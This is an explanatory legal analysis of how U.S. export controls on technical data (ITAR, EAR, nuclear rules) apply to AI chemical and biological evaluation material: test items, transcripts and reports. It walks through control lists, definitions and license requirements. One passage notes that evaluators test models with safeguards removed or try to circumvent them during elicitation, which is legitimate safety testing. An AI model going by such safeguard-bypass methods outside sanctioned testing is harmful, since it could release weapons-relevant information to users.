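# Applying U.S. Export Control Rules on Technical Data to Hazardous AI Evaluation Material

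## The two export control regimes and the material that AI evaluators handle

Export controls are laws that limit what people may send to other countries and to foreign nationals. United States law treats the transfer of information as an export, just as it does the shipment of missiles, machine tools or advanced chips. An engineer exports weapon drawings by emailing them to Toronto or by explaining them aloud to a Canadian visitor in Ohio. Most of these controls are in two sets of regulations. The International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which the State Department administers, cover military items and information about them. The Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which the Commerce Department administers, cover "dual-use" items, which have both civilian and military uses, along with some less sensitive military items.

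Companies that build large AI models have run into both export control regimes. Before releasing a model, they commonly test whether it could help someone make a chemical or biological weapon, and the questions, answers and reports from these tests may contain the kind of information the regulations restrict. *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity* (Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel, 2025) recounts how OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI all disclosed between June and August 2025 that their models often outperformed human experts in biology. The problem became pressing after these disclosures. When the White House science office (OSTP, 2025) then asked which federal rules needlessly hinder AI, OpenAI's reply, signed by Lehane (2025) on October 27, named export controls among the obstacles to safety testing.

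### The ITAR and the Munitions List

*22 CFR Part 120*, the opening part of the ITAR, cites section 38 of the Arms Export Control Act as its authority. That section lets the President control the export and import of "defense articles" and "defense services". An executive order delegates that power to the Secretary of State, and the Directorate of Defense Trade Controls (DDTC) exercises it day to day.

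The U.S. Munitions List (USML) defines what counts as a defense article. It has 21 categories, according to the Defense Department's purchasing guidance, *Identifying USML items*. A category usually lists finished items first, then major systems and parts, and finally technical data, which is roughly the information someone would need to design, make or operate the items above it. This information is therefore a defense article in its own right. In biology, the list covers agents specifically designed or modified for military purposes, along with the technical data about them.

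An exporter must get DDTC's approval before exporting a defense article, unless an exemption applies. Here, a license is a document from DDTC that permits a specific export, and an exemption is a provision in the regulations that permits the export without a license.

Under a note in the ITAR, an item's intended use after export, military or civilian, does not by itself determine whether the ITAR controls it. Safety testers handle hazardous information to prevent its misuse, and that motive may well help them obtain an approval, but by the note's logic it does not remove the information from ITAR control.

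### The EAR and the Commerce Control List

The EAR rest on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, and the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers them. Under BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, the regulations apply to all items in the United States and all U.S.-origin items wherever they are located, except for a set of exclusions and items that another agency exclusively controls. Lawyers call the items covered "subject to the EAR".

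An item can be "subject to the EAR" and need no license. The phrase misleads newcomers, and the regulation includes a warning against misreading it. A license is required only where another provision imposes that requirement, which depends on what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it and what they will do with it.

For the first of those, exporters consult the Commerce Control List (CCL). Each entry has an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN), which begins with a digit for one of ten categories and a letter for one of five product groups. Category 1 covers chemicals, microorganisms and toxins. Group E is "technology", the EAR's term for information needed to develop, produce or use an item. Entries that start with 1E therefore cover technology for category 1 items, and these are the CCL entries most likely to apply to a biological evaluation. Bloomfield and colleagues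 cite proprietary information on how to produce listed pathogens and toxins as the typical case.

Under the ITAR, an exporter assumes that approval is necessary and looks for an exemption, whereas under the EAR, the exporter looks for a reason why approval would be necessary. Biological information going to a close ally often needs no license under the EAR but almost always needs one under the ITAR.

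### What counts as an export

The two regimes largely agree on the basic meaning of "export." Sending an item out of the country by any means is an export. So is releasing controlled information to a foreign person inside the United States, which both sets of regulations call a deemed export. Someone can release information without handing over a file, by sharing it in conversation or in writing, or by letting a foreign person inspect an item that reveals it.

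An individual is a foreign person if they are not a U.S. citizen, a lawful permanent resident, or a protected individual such as a refugee or asylee. The ITAR's term also covers companies not organized to do business in the United States, and foreign governments and their agencies. A British government institute that tests American models is therefore a foreign person, regardless of who works there.

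A transfer from one person in the United States to another is not an export under either regime if the recipient is not a foreign person. A team made up only of citizens and green-card holders, all working in the country, could therefore share its most sensitive transcripts internally without exporting anything. But many of the leading biosecurity specialists come from Canada, the United Kingdom and the European Union, and a lab that excludes them gets a worse evaluation.

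Other agencies have their own rules. *Export Control Regulatory Agencies*, a staff guide from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, also lists the Treasury Department, which runs economic sanctions, and the Department of Energy and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which control nuclear exports. The nuclear rules are relevant because developers usually test for nuclear and radiological risks alongside chemical and biological ones. Some information about nuclear weapons is "Restricted Data", which people may transfer only as the Atomic Energy Act authorizes, and neither DDTC nor BIS can waive that requirement.

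### The order of review

BIS's *Commerce Control List Order of Review* requires exporters to check the U.S. Munitions List (USML) first. If the USML describes the item, the ITAR govern it even if the exporter would find the other regime more convenient, and the exporter does not need to check the CCL.

If the USML does not describe an item, and the item is subject to the EAR, the exporter turns to the CCL and uses the item's general characteristics to find the likely category and product group. The exporter first checks the "600 series", which covers military items that the State Department once controlled, and a parallel set of entries for spacecraft. An item that fits one of these entries belongs there even if another ECCN also describes it. If none of them fits, the exporter reads through the remaining entries one by one.

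An item that is subject to the EAR but matches no entry is designated EAR99. Most exports of EAR99 items need no license, but some do because the recipient, end use or destination triggers a separate restriction.

A list of three categories tends to obscure the fact that the EAR do not cover information outside their definition of "technology". A test score might be classified as EAR99, or it might not be subject to the EAR at all, in which case someone who wants to email it would have much less to worry about.

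Exporters normally do this sorting themselves, and they face civil and criminal penalties if they get it wrong. If they are unsure whether the USML covers something, they can ask DDTC for a commodity jurisdiction determination. State makes these determinations in consultation with other departments, including Defense and Commerce. DDTC must give a preliminary response within 10 working days of receiving a complete request. If there is no final answer after 45 days, the applicant may ask for faster handling, but the 45-day mark is not a deadline for DDTC to decide. AI labs, under competitive pressure, try to finish an evaluation within weeks.

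### How an evaluation runs, and what it leaves behind

A capability evaluation tests what a model can do. In chemistry and biology, it starts with specialists writing test items, which may be multiple-choice questions, short-answer questions, long open-ended requests, or multistep tasks that the model carries out with some independence. For many formats, the writers also prepare an answer key or grading guide. Sometimes they give the test to people to get a human baseline, so those people see the items too.

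Next the evaluators put the items to the model and try to bring out its full ability, a step known as elicitation. They may test a version without its usual safeguards, or try to get around those safeguards, because a refusal shows little about what the model knows. Human experts or a second model, depending on the format, then grade the answers. The results go into a report with scores, comparisons and a judgment about risk. Finally, the developer uses the results to repair weak safeguards, which can mean showing the worst answers to another group of engineers.

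*Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models* (Ackerman, Wilson and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot that illustrates how many people may see evaluation material. The team ran 1,010 open-ended prompts about bacterial threats through several versions of an openly available model and, after filtering, kept 942 pairs of prompt and response. Fifteen outside specialists graded them. Some had doctoral-level training in microbiology or a neighboring field, and others knew biodefense or the covert operations of terrorists and states. Each graded roughly 200 to 400 pairs in an online tool, on their own schedule, and rated every response for accuracy, completeness, novelty, safety and the likelihood that a user would accept it. On those figures, about three to six specialists read each response. If any of the fifteen had been a foreign person, every controlled response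 shown to that person would have been a release.

Reporting test results can add more recipients. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) propose a standard, *STREAM (ChemBio)*, for how developers write up these tests. They ask for an example item with a response, the number and type of items, the elicitation methods, and the reasoning from scores to conclusions. Where publishing a detail could help an attacker, they recommend leaving it out of the public report and giving it to an independent third party, such as a government AI institute, which then contributes a statement. This is sensible security practice, but it matters for export control because it sends the most sensitive part of the file to a new recipient, which may be a foreign government.

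All this work yields three kinds of material, and the law may treat them quite differently.

| Material | What it contains | Who commonly sees it |
|---|---|---|
| Test items with answer keys | Questions or tasks, plus the correct answers or grading guide where one exists | Lab staff, contractors and academics who write or review items; graders; people who sit the test for a human baseline |
| Elicitation transcripts | The prompts and everything the model wrote in response | Lab testers, contract evaluators, expert graders, engineers who repair safeguards |
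| Capability findings | Scores, expert judgments and written reports on what the model can do | Lab leadership, outside evaluators, government institutes and, in a trimmed version, the public |

The hazard varies across the materials in the table. An answer key can contain a vetted, correct solution, which is why Ackerman and colleagues consider their dataset less risky without standard answers. A transcript can contain technical detail that no one on the project wrote or expected. A finding may be just a percentage or a forty-page report that quotes the transcripts at length.

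Bloomfield and colleagues describe a small group of outside evaluators that frequently includes foreign nationals. They name Deloitte Consulting and Nemesys Insights among the contractors, and the U.K. AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) among the government partners.

### The five questions

Whether any one transfer of this material is lawful comes down to a chain of questions:

1. Does the USML or the CCL control the information?
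2. Does an exclusion take it back out, for instance because it is already public?
3. Has anyone released it to a foreign person, or sent it abroad?
4. Does the law regulate the activity itself, apart from any transfer of information?
5. If the answers so far point to a restriction, does a license, exemption or exception authorize what the parties want to do?

A "no" to the first or third question, or a "yes" to the second, normally means that the controls on information do not apply. A team still has to consider the fourth question, because the EAR also restrict certain things that U.S. persons do anywhere in the world in support of weapons programs, and the ITAR regulate assistance to foreign persons as a "defense service".

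Suppose a lab in Boston hires a French microbiologist, who is in the country on a work visa, to grade 300 transcripts. The lab needs to answer the first question for each transcript, or at least for each type. Many will contain nothing beyond what is in a textbook, some may match a CCL entry, and a few could conceivably reach the USML. The second question is unlikely to help much with the transcripts that may be controlled, since confidential test results generally do not count as public. The answer to the third becomes "yes" when the grader opens the first controlled page. On the fourth, Bloomfield and colleagues think that good-faith testing should fall outside the EAR's restrictions on supporting weapons work, but they want BIS to confirm it. The answer to the fifth depends on the regime. France belongs to the Australia Group, the governments that coordinate controls on chemical and biological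 weapons materials, and the EAR require no license to share certain biological technologies with its nationals. The lab needs DDTC's approval, which can take a month or more, before it shares anything controlled under the ITAR.

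## What the ITAR counts as technical data

The ITAR controls a document only if it satisfies both the definition of "technical data" and the USML entry for the weapon, agent or tool it is about. Many pages in an evaluation file will fail one of these tests, because they explain ordinary science or concern something the USML does not list.

### The definition

eCFR's *Technical data*, the government's online text of ITAR section 120.33, lists four kinds of technical data. The main one is information "required for" work on a defense article at any stage, from design and production to operation, testing, repair and modification. An answer that explains how to operate a weapon or check that it works can therefore qualify, even if it doesn't explain how to make one. The format makes no difference. The definition includes blueprints, photographs and instructions as examples, and a chat transcript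 can contain instructions just as a manual can.

Classified information is treated more strictly, because it only has to relate to a defense article, a defense service or a "600 series" item on the CCL, and the "required" test does not apply. USML Category XVII also covers classified technical data that no other category lists. "Classified" means formally classified by the U.S. government or another government, so a company cannot make a document classified by marking it "confidential". The rule on classified information matters mainly when a government partner lends a lab classified questions or compares a model's answers with classified findings.

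The definition also includes information covered by an invention secrecy order, which the patent office issues to make an inventor keep a patent application secret. Such orders will seldom come up in an evaluation.

The last kind is software "directly related" to defense articles, which could include tools that a lab's evaluators build. Category XIV, the USML's chemical and biological category, lists modeling and simulation tools for designing, developing or using such weapons, but only if they were developed or produced with Defense Department funding. State has explained that similar funding language elsewhere in the category includes grants as well as contracts, with no minimum amount. A specialized simulator that a contractor builds for an evaluation with a Defense Department grant might therefore fit the entry. A general-purpose chatbot does not fit it on its face, even if it answers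 weapons questions well.

### "Required" and "directly related"

The ITAR do not define "required", although the main clause of the definition of technical data depends on it. On a broad reading, the word covers everything a weapons maker needs to know, including how to keep a bacterial culture alive. On a narrow reading, it covers only the information responsible for the features that put the item on the USML. A large share of biology transcripts would be technical data only under the broad reading.

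In a proposed rule, *International Traffic in Arms* (2015), the Department of State acknowledged that "required" had never been defined and suggested the narrow reading. This would limit the term to whatever part of the data is "peculiarly responsible" for giving an item the performance, characteristics or functions that the USML controls. The wording came from the EAR and from the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of governments that coordinates controls on conventional arms and dual-use goods.

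The proposal used bombers as an example. The USML lists bombers without a performance figure, so the controlled characteristic is that the aircraft is a bomber. Information peculiar to making an aircraft a bomber would be "required", however minor, but information that served equally well for a military transport plane would not.

A note then set out how to tell whether information was "peculiarly responsible". An exporter would start by assuming that it was, if anyone used it, or meant to use it, in developing, producing, operating or maintaining a defense article. The exporter could then escape that result in any of four ways:

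- State had decided otherwise in a commodity jurisdiction determination.
- The information was identical to information used with a non-defense item that had reached production.
- Its developers knew that it would serve both defense articles and other items.
- Its developers made it for general-purpose items, with no particular product in mind.

State never adopted this definition. The Department of State's *International Traffic in Arms* (2016) finalized some other parts of the package and left the remaining definitions to later rules. When the Department of State (2022) gathered the ITAR's definitions into one place, it adopted the 2015 definitions of "development" and "production", partly to bring technical data closer to the EAR's "technology". The current section 120.33 cites definitions of "software" and "public domain" but neither defines "required" nor cites a definition of it.

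State wrote in 2015 that its new wording for the main clause, which it later abandoned, would not change the scope of technical data. This suggests that the department already understood the word in something like the narrow sense. The statement is useful evidence, but it does not bind DDTC, and a lab that classified its transcripts on this basis alone would be taking a legal risk.

The second phrase, "directly related", appears in the USML itself. In eCFR's *The United States Munitions List*, paragraph (m) of Category XIV controls technical data "directly related to" the articles in the category's other paragraphs, and the other categories have similar paragraphs. The entry does not explain the phrase either. The Department of State explained in another note to the 2015 proposal that unclassified information generally has the same status as the item to which it directly relates, even when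 that item later becomes part of something else. For example, production information for an aircraft part on the CCL stays under the EAR even when the part will go into a USML aircraft. By the same reasoning, information about growing a natural pathogen directly relates to that pathogen, and would not become ITAR technical data because a weapons maker might later use it.

Case law gives some support to a narrow reading. In *United States v. Edler Industries* (1978), an appeal from convictions for exporting technical data without a license, the Ninth Circuit read the controls as reaching only data significantly and directly related to specific articles on the Munitions List. It sent the case back for a new trial. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel relied on *Edler* in 1981 when it advised on how to interpret the technical data provisions. Its examples of speech at risk included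 a university lecture and an engineer's conversation at home with foreign friends about theory. The court in *Edler* was interpreting an older statute and older regulations, so the decision does not settle what the current text means. But the Ninth Circuit covers California, where OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have their headquarters, and a lab there would cite it.

### What the definition leaves out

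Section 120.33 excludes general scientific, mathematical or engineering principles "commonly taught in schools, colleges, and universities". This exclusion probably exempts more evaluation material than any other part of the definition. For example, it covers a model's explanation of how the immune system recognizes a virus, a general principle that thousands of students learn every year. Graduate-level material can also qualify, because the exclusion doesn't depend on difficulty.

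The limits of the exclusion for commonly taught principles are less clear. No rule fixes how many universities must teach something before it is "commonly" taught. A detailed laboratory protocol is also hard to describe as a "principle", even if some professors teach it. In 2015, State proposed narrowing the exclusion to material released through a catalog course or its teaching laboratory. It did not adopt that language, so a textbook principle is still excluded from technical data when it appears in a transcript instead of a classroom.

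Another exclusion covers basic marketing information on the function or purpose of a defense article, along with general system descriptions. The drafters evidently had sales brochures in mind, but the exclusion also seems to cover a sentence stating what a class of agent does or what a detector is for. The regulation does not define when a description stops being general, and a long report can pass that point gradually as it moves from summary to detail.

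The definition also excludes information in the public domain, which has its own rules, and certain spacecraft telemetry data, which evaluators can ignore.

### Chemical agents

Category XIV covers "toxicological agents", meaning chemical and biological agents and associated equipment. Paragraph (a) lists nerve agents, blister agents and incapacitating agents by name or chemical family, and paragraph (c) lists key precursors, the ingredients used to make them. A listed nerve agent is a defense article regardless of who made it or why. Information required to produce it is therefore technical data unless one of the exclusions applies.

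The Department of State last rewrote the whole category in its *Amendment to the International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (2016), which took effect on December 31 of that year. The rewrite was part of a broader reform meant to draw a "bright line" between the USML and the CCL. The draft introduced the chemical list with the words "to include", and one commenter asked whether the list was complete or only gave examples. State changed the words to "as follows" to make the list exhaustive.

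The same rule, however, added a final entry for unlisted chemical warfare agents "adapted for use in war", meaning agents modified or selected to make them more effective at causing casualties or damage. The rest of the list is closed, so this entry is the part of paragraph (a) most likely to matter if a model proposes an unfamiliar compound. A note excludes twelve substances, including chlorine, from paragraph (a), and the CCL covers various other chemicals not adapted for war.

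The list also changes. Effective September 15, 2025, the Department of State's *International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (2025) added several groups of nerve agents, following changes to the strictest schedule of the Chemical Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans such weapons. The same answer key on one of those agents could have been outside the category during one round of testing and inside it during the next. A lab that reuses a test set should therefore repeat the review from time to time.

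### Modified biological agents

A biological agent is not controlled by name alone. Before 2016, the category covered agents that someone had developed or modified "for the purpose of" increasing their capacity to cause casualties, degrade equipment or damage crops. Rensselaer's *Export Controlled Materials*, a university guide, still quotes that wording as the rule. The current text drops the purpose test and controls an agent if it meets both requirements of either of two new tests.

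The first route is for genetically modified agents. The agent must be one of twelve listed pathogens or toxin producers, or a non-natural genetic element of one. State took the list from "Tier 1" of the federal select agent regulations, which govern who may possess dangerous pathogens and toxins. The agent must also carry a genetic modification that does not occur in nature and is known or reasonably expected to increase the agent's persistence in the environment or its ability to defeat defenses such as detection, protective equipment, immunity or medical treatment.

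The second route covers physically modified agents from a longer list, the pathogens and toxins under three CCL entries. Someone must have processed or formulated the agent in one of several specified ways, and this must be known or reasonably expected to increase its persistence, its dispersal or its ability to defeat defenses.

A transcript might describe how to culture a natural strain of one of the twelve listed pathogens. The strain has no non-natural modification, so it does not qualify under the first route. If nobody has processed it in the specified ways, it does not qualify under the second either. The Department of State confirmed in 2016 that Tier 1 pathogens and toxins that do not meet the criteria remain on the CCL, in ECCN 1C351. The EAR governs information about them.

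That holds for most natural pathogens, but a natural strain can still fall under the USML through the second route, which does not depend on genetic change. The category also lists some defensive products, including antibodies and similar materials for detecting the twelve agents, if the Defense Department was their only funder. Classified information is subject to a separate, stricter rule. A note excludes agents shown to be too weakened to cause disease, as well as genetic material that cannot produce a functional agent.

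Sometimes only part of a transcript could be technical data. The 2022 definition of "development" includes modifying the design of an existing item, and State explained that such a change creates a distinct design. If the model first describes culturing the natural strain and then describes a specific genetic change that would help the strain defeat treatment, only the later passage would be a candidate for technical data, because the modified strain is a different item, which the USML lists.

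Several commenters on the 2016 rule raised similar problems, and State's replies are the best available guide to how it reads the category. One commenter objected that the rule would extend ITAR control to technical data and research on the agents in paragraph (b). State did not dispute this, but answered that this control was appropriate because the revised paragraph covered only "specific weaponized biological agents" and the old paragraph had already covered all of them.

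Two commenters wanted the test for genetically modified agents to depend on the purpose of the research. State refused because the reform had long aimed to avoid controls based on intent or end use. This is probably the most important reply for safety testers, because it confirms for Category XIV what the ITAR's general note on intended use already implies, that a protective motive does not by itself take material outside the controls.

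State also rejected these requests for exemptions:

- Four commenters asked it to restore an exclusion for agents modified for civil uses. State thought the new criteria narrow enough that they would not catch civil modifications that do not merit control.
- One wanted an exclusion for research that federal health and agriculture agencies, such as the National Institutes of Health, had paid for. State called it too broad.
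- Four argued that existing federal oversight of dangerous pathogens was sufficient. State answered that those programs do not share the ITAR's national security and foreign policy aims.

Researchers did win one significant change. Four commenters pointed out that scientists do not normally test for the controlled traits and might have to start doing so to avoid breaking the law by accident, so State limited the rule to increases that are "known to or are reasonably expected to" result. Laboratories therefore do not have to run dangerous experiments just to classify their samples.

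It helps AI evaluators less, because much of their work is forming expectations. An expert who grades a model's proposed modification as likely to succeed may create the evidence that brings the proposal within the rule. State did not explain whose expectation counts or how confident that person has to be.

Another commenter described a laboratory tool that produces a single protein from a listed virus and is harmless by itself. State replied that the rule, especially when read with the note on non-functional genetic material, would not control the tool unless it met the modification criteria. So a slight connection to a listed pathogen is not enough to put an item in the category.

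One commenter went further and called the old paragraph an "empty box", arguing that licensing biological weapons for export would violate the Biological Weapons Convention. State disagreed because the convention permits work for protective purposes, such as developing countermeasures, and a license can authorize exports for that work. The reply is mildly encouraging for evaluators, whose aims are also protective, because it shows that State does not rule out every export in this category.

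### Nuclear weapons, missiles and explosives

Category XVI, "Nuclear Weapons Related Articles", lists tools that model or simulate the environments created by nuclear detonations, or the effects of those environments on people and equipment. It also lists specially designed parts and test equipment for these tools. Despite its title, the category does not include nuclear weapon design, and its technical data paragraph covers information directly related to the tools.

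The Atomic Energy Act, rather than the ITAR, governs information about nuclear weapons. Category XVI refers readers to section 120.5(c) of the ITAR, which says the ITAR do not apply to the extent that the Department of Energy or the Nuclear Regulatory Commission controls an export under the Act. The Act's class of secret information, called Restricted Data, covers the design, manufacture and use of nuclear weapons and the production of the nuclear material in them, unless the government has declassified it. The Department of Energy has long maintained that Restricted Data includes information that private people generate without access to government secrets. If that view is right, Restricted Data could include a model's output.

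The Department of Energy's 10 CFR Part 810 is the main rule for unclassified nuclear technology. It regulates assistance to foreign atomic energy activities, including technology for reactors, uranium enrichment and spent-fuel reprocessing. A lab with a difficult nuclear transcript should take it to the Department of Energy first, since an ITAR license would not authorize the transfer.

Evaluators' questions about delivering an agent or about conventional attacks may also involve Categories IV and V. Category IV covers missiles, rockets, bombs, mines and their non-nuclear warheads, and Category V covers explosives, propellants and incendiary agents. Category IV also lists equipment specially designed for handling or detonating improvised explosive devices, which State made a separate item in its 2025 revision, so the ITAR can apply to information about some crude weapons as well as to the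 products of defense contractors.

### Asking DDTC for a ruling

If a lab still doubts whether the USML covers its material, it can request a commodity jurisdiction determination. Section 120.4 states the policy and section 120.12 sets out the procedure, which was developed around physical products. An old edition of the Department of State's *International Traffic in Arms Regulations* required five copies of the request letter and any brochures or specifications for the article. Applicants still provide a history of the product's design, development and use. A night-vision camera, for example, has a model number and a specification sheet, and a ruling on one unit applies to every identical unit.

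A finished set of 500 evaluation questions with answers fits this pattern reasonably well. It is a stable document, its writers can explain where each item came from, and a ruling on it could remain useful for years if neither the questions nor the USML changed. Transcripts fit badly because each run of the model produces new text, so a ruling on last month's transcripts would not settle the status of this month's. A single file may also mix textbook biology with one passage about a controlled modification.

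A lab might instead describe a type of material, such as answer keys about the natural strains of listed pathogens. It is unsettled whether DDTC would rule on a type of text without seeing each document. The lab could also ask for an advisory opinion, a less formal statement of the department's view that would offer less protection than a determination.

Requesting a commodity jurisdiction determination carries its own risk, because DDTC can conclude that something deserves ITAR control even though it meets none of the existing criteria. DDTC can then place it in Category XXI, which the Department of State describes as covering articles "not otherwise enumerated". The Department also uses commodity jurisdiction reviews to decide which USML entries to revise. Except for firearms, which have a separate test, it aims to keep on the list only items that provide a critical military or intelligence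 advantage. A well-prepared request could persuade officials that routine safety tests provide no such advantage, or it could draw their attention to a kind of information they had never considered controlling.

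## What the EAR counts as controlled technology

Evaluation material that the USML does not cover may still need a license under the EAR. An exporter first has to determine whether the information is "technology", which includes nearly any practical instruction about a physical item. The exporter then has to check whether a CCL entry covers it. Most practical instruction is not covered by any entry, largely because of the word "required".

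### Development, production and use

BIS's *Definitions of Terms* (Part 772 of the EAR) defines "technology" as information necessary for the "development", "production", "use", operation, installation, maintenance, repair, overhaul or refurbishing of an item. A CCL entry can add other stages, and one of the biological entries adds disposal. The information can be in any form, as under the ITAR.

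"Development" means everything before serial production, including design research, design concepts, prototype testing and pilot production schemes. "Production" means all production stages, from product engineering and manufacture to inspection, testing and quality assurance. These terms fit manufactured goods better than microbes. A natural virus isn't designed, so information about one is hardly "development" technology, but growing it, purifying it and checking the quality of the result look like "production". Both terms make sense for an engineered strain, because a note to the definition of "technology" treats a modified design as a new item.

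The EAR defines "use" as operation, installation, maintenance, repair, overhaul and refurbishing. Because the list uses "and", BIS has long treated information as "use" technology only if it covers all six elements. BIS considered replacing "and" with "or" in 2005 but decided against it in 2006. If an entry names particular elements instead of "use", it covers only those elements.

ECCN 2E301 covers "use" technology for listed chemical and biological production equipment, so a model's explanation of how to run a listed fermenter should fall outside that entry if it doesn't cover overhaul. ECCN 1E607, a "600 series" entry for items such as military protective gear, instead lists operation, maintenance and the other activities separately and joins them with "or", so operating instructions alone can fall under it.

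None of the technology entries for precursors, pathogens and toxins mentions "use", so as worded they do not control an answer about what someone could do with a listed pathogen after growing it. The ITAR's definition of technical data, by contrast, expressly includes operation. The ITAR may cover part of this gap, because information about turning a pathogen into a weapon may concern a processed or modified agent that the USML lists.

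### Why "required" narrows the class

Most technology entries in Category 1 cover technology "according to the General Technology Note", a short text attached to the CCL that limits control to technology "required" for a listed item. The EAR define "required" technology as only the portion "peculiarly responsible for achieving or exceeding the controlled performance levels, characteristics or functions". State borrowed this language for its abandoned 2015 proposal.

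BIS illustrates "required" with a product that the CCL controls only if it operates at 400 MHz or more. Production technologies A, B and C let a manufacturer reach 399 MHz, and adding D and E lets it reach 400 MHz or above. The manufacturer needs all five to make the controlled product, but only D and E are "required", because they bring the product up to the 400 MHz threshold.

"Required" is therefore a much harder test to meet than "necessary." A transcript of a model's instructions for growing a listed bacterium might cover sterile technique, a standard growth medium and the operation of a centrifuge. These are all necessary, but they would work equally well for a harmless species, so they correspond to A, B and C. A step that overcomes a difficulty specific to the listed species corresponds to D or E.

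A pathogen has no performance threshold comparable to 400 MHz. Under a note to the definition, its controlled characteristic therefore comes from the ordinary dictionary meaning of the listed item, as in the State Department's bomber example. For a bacterium listed by name, the characteristic is presumably just being that bacterium.

The phrase "peculiarly responsible" is less settled. BIS proposed a definition in 2015, in *Revisions to Definitions in the Export Administration Regulations*, alongside State's similar proposal for the ITAR. The final rule (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2016) revised the definitions of "technology" and "required" but did not include "peculiarly responsible" among its defined terms. Part 772 comes closest to explaining the phrase in an example about a garage door opener, under the separate term "specially designed". In that example, a device is peculiarly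 responsible for a controlled function if it has a "direct and proximate causal relationship" to that function that is "central or special".

Required technology "may be shared by different products", so a lab can't show that a passage is uncontrolled merely by pointing out that someone also uses the same method on an unlisted organism. The better reading is probably that control depends on what the information contributes. A general culture method contributes nothing specific to the listed species, whereas a method that solves a problem particular to that species stays "required" even if it later proves useful elsewhere.

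The other difficulty is that a language model often helps by choosing among ordinary steps, putting them in order and spotting why an attempt failed. The work may succeed because of that selection, even though each step is general. Part 772 does not address whether a selection of general steps can itself be peculiarly responsible for the result, so a lab could defend either answer.

Information that is necessary but not "required" does not leave the EAR. It is usually EAR99, which matters for the weapons end-use rules below.

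### The chemical and biological lists

The technology entries depend on lists of physical things. Most of those lists come from the Australia Group, which by BIS's count had 43 members in 2023, including the United States.

ECCN 1C350 lists 84 chemicals that can serve as precursors for toxic agents, according to the eCFR text of the CCL. Many have large civilian markets, and a retail consumer product that contains one as a normal ingredient is EAR99. The entry controls chemicals by structure rather than by name. The 2023 Federal Register rule *Implementation of Australia Group Decisions From 2021 and 2022 Virtual Meetings* clarified a technical note on this point, and the entry now expressly covers isotopically labeled forms and all possible stereoisomers (versions of a molecule with the same atoms and bonds in a different spatial arrangement).

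The nerve agents themselves are on the USML, so a transcript that describes a synthesis step by step might begin with EAR technology for making a precursor and end with ITAR technical data on making the agent.

ECCN 1C351 covers human and animal pathogens and toxins, including 58 entries for viruses on the Australia Group's list and one virus that only the United States adds. It excludes vaccines but includes weakened strains in any quantity, even those that federal health and agriculture agencies have dropped from their lists of dangerous agents. A weakened strain can therefore still be controlled even if the USML leaves it out.

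ECCN 1C353 covers genetic elements and genetically modified organisms, and 1C354 covers plant pathogens. The 2023 rule also clarified that the controls on viral genetic elements cover their translated products, meaning the proteins made from them.

Four technology entries attach to these materials and to a few industrial chemicals with a history as weapons.

| Entry | What the technology is for | Stages covered |
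|---|---|---|
| 1E001 | Precursors, pathogens, toxins, genetic elements and modified organisms in 1C350, 1C351, 1C353 and 1C354, along with many other category 1 items | Development and production |
| 1E350 | Facilities designed or intended to produce 1C350 precursors | Plant design, choice of equipment, supervision of construction or operation, training, and advice on specific problems |
| 1E351 | The same chemicals and biological materials as in the first row | Disposal |
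| 1E355 | Four toxic chemicals, including phosgene and hydrogen cyanide | Production |

Evaluators will encounter 1E001 most often, since most tests focus on questions about making or modifying an agent. 1E350 could cover some answers about scaling up, such as advice on equipping a plant that makes a listed precursor. Even instructions for destroying a dangerous culture are controlled technology if they are specific enough to count as "required".

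The license requirement in section 742.2 does not quite match entry 1E001. The entry applies chemical and biological controls to technology for both the development and the production of listed pathogens. Section 742.2, as BIS printed it in its 2023 rule, *Allied Governments Favorable Treatment*, mentions only production and disposal of these materials. Someone could argue that development technology for an engineered strain needs no license on chemical and biological grounds, but a cautious lab would follow the entry and assume that it does.

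### From an ECCN to a license requirement

BIS's *Commerce Control List Overview and the Country Chart*, Part 738 of the EAR, explains how to determine whether an export needs a license. Each ECCN lists one or more reasons for control, such as "CB" for chemical and biological weapons or "AT" for anti-terrorism. Most reasons come with a column number. The exporter finds the destination's row in the Country Chart and checks each column that the ECCN lists. An "X" means that the exporter needs a license unless a license exception applies. If there is more than one "X", the exporter needs a license or an applicable exception for each.

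An ECCN's number does not always show which controls apply to a particular technology. Last three digits from 300 to 399 usually indicate chemical and biological controls, and 000 to 099 indicate national security controls. 1E001 has a national security number because that reason takes precedence, but its national security controls apply only to technology for certain materials other than pathogens. An exporter of pathogen technology has to check the entry's chemical and biological controls.

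Technology for producing a listed virus, for example, falls under 1E001, which places it in CB Column 2 and AT Column 1. Under section 742.2, CB Column 2 technology requires a license for every destination except Australia Group members.

**United Kingdom.** The UK belongs to the Australia Group, so its row on the chart has no mark in Column 2. As of March 2026, the row has a single "X", which must be for CB Column 1 because that column applies to every country. The transfer therefore needs no license.

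India has five marks, more than the UK, but it is also a member of the Australia Group. It has no mark in CB Column 2 or AT Column 1, so again no license is required.

**China.** China is not a member, so the exporter needs a license.

The same steps apply to a deemed export, with the foreign person's country taking the place of the destination.

The results for Britain and India can reverse if the toxin is different. 1E001 assigns technology for ricin and saxitoxin to CB Column 1, which requires a license for all destinations, including Canada. The 2023 rule listed the two toxins at 1C351.d.14 and .d.15, but a later rule in the Federal Register (2024) gave neosaxitoxin its own paragraph and moved them to .d.15 and .d.16.

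The main control on 1E355 is based on the Chemical Weapons Convention, not the chart. It requires a license only for exports to countries outside the treaty, except Israel and Taiwan. All three recipients' countries are parties to the treaty, and none has a mark under AT Column 1 on the chart.

| Recipient's country | Producing a listed virus (1E001) | Producing ricin or saxitoxin (1E001) | Producing phosgene (1E355) |
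|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | No license | License | No license |
| India | No license | License | No license |
| China | License | License | No license |

As the last column shows, the license requirements follow treaties and agreements among governments rather than how dangerous the information is. A lab that sorted its transcripts only by how alarming they were would get some of these answers wrong.

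Until December 8, 2023, pathogen and toxin technology was in CB Column 1 and needed a license even for the UK. BIS moved most of it to Column 2 because Australia Group members have comparable controls and because its licensing record showed little risk. In 2021, BIS approved about 1,000 applications to send these materials and technologies to member countries and denied none. Older guidance can therefore overstate the licensing requirements. For example, Rensselaer's guide describes listed pathogens as "very likely to need an export license", which is no longer true of most transfers to member countries.

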